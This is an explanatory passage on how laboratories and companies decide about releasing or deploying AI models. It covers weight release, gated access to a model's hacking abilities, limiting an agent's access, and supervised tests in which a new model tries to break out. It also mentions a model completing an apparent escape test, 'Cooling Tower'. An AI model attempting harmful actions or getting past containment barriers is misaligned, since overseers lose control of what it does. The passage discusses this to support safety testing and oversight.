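A laboratory deciding whether to publish a model's weights should start from the model, because it cannot list the deployments that strangers will build or take the weights back. It should test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The decision also depends on what is already public, because a release adds less risk if people can already download an equally able model. AISI notes that release also has benefits, since users can run open models privately and adapt them, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

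A laboratory that keeps the weights and sells access has more options. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and planned to offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI learned from testing the model that it needed such limits, and it could impose them because it controlled the deployment.

A company approving an agent is usually better off starting with the agent's reach. It can inspect the agent's access before running any tests, and may be able to remove the worst effects with little effort. Tests of the model then matter most for the dangerous access that remains. An assistant that can only read one folder and write a summary for its owner needs little testing for hacking ability, while an agent that can run code on a company's network needs a great deal.

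A company that replaces a model should do both analyses, because the new model may attempt harmful actions more or less often and may get past different barriers. The company should compare the old and new models on its own tasks, then have the new one try to break out under supervision, with the token budget it will have in use. OpenAI's guide recommends deciding in advance what should trigger another review. The triggers should include a new version released under the same name, as well as a new model. The checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower was a later version of a model that AISI had already tested. A company that runs downloaded weights does not have to watch for unannounced new versions, because the developer cannot change those weights without the company's knowledge.
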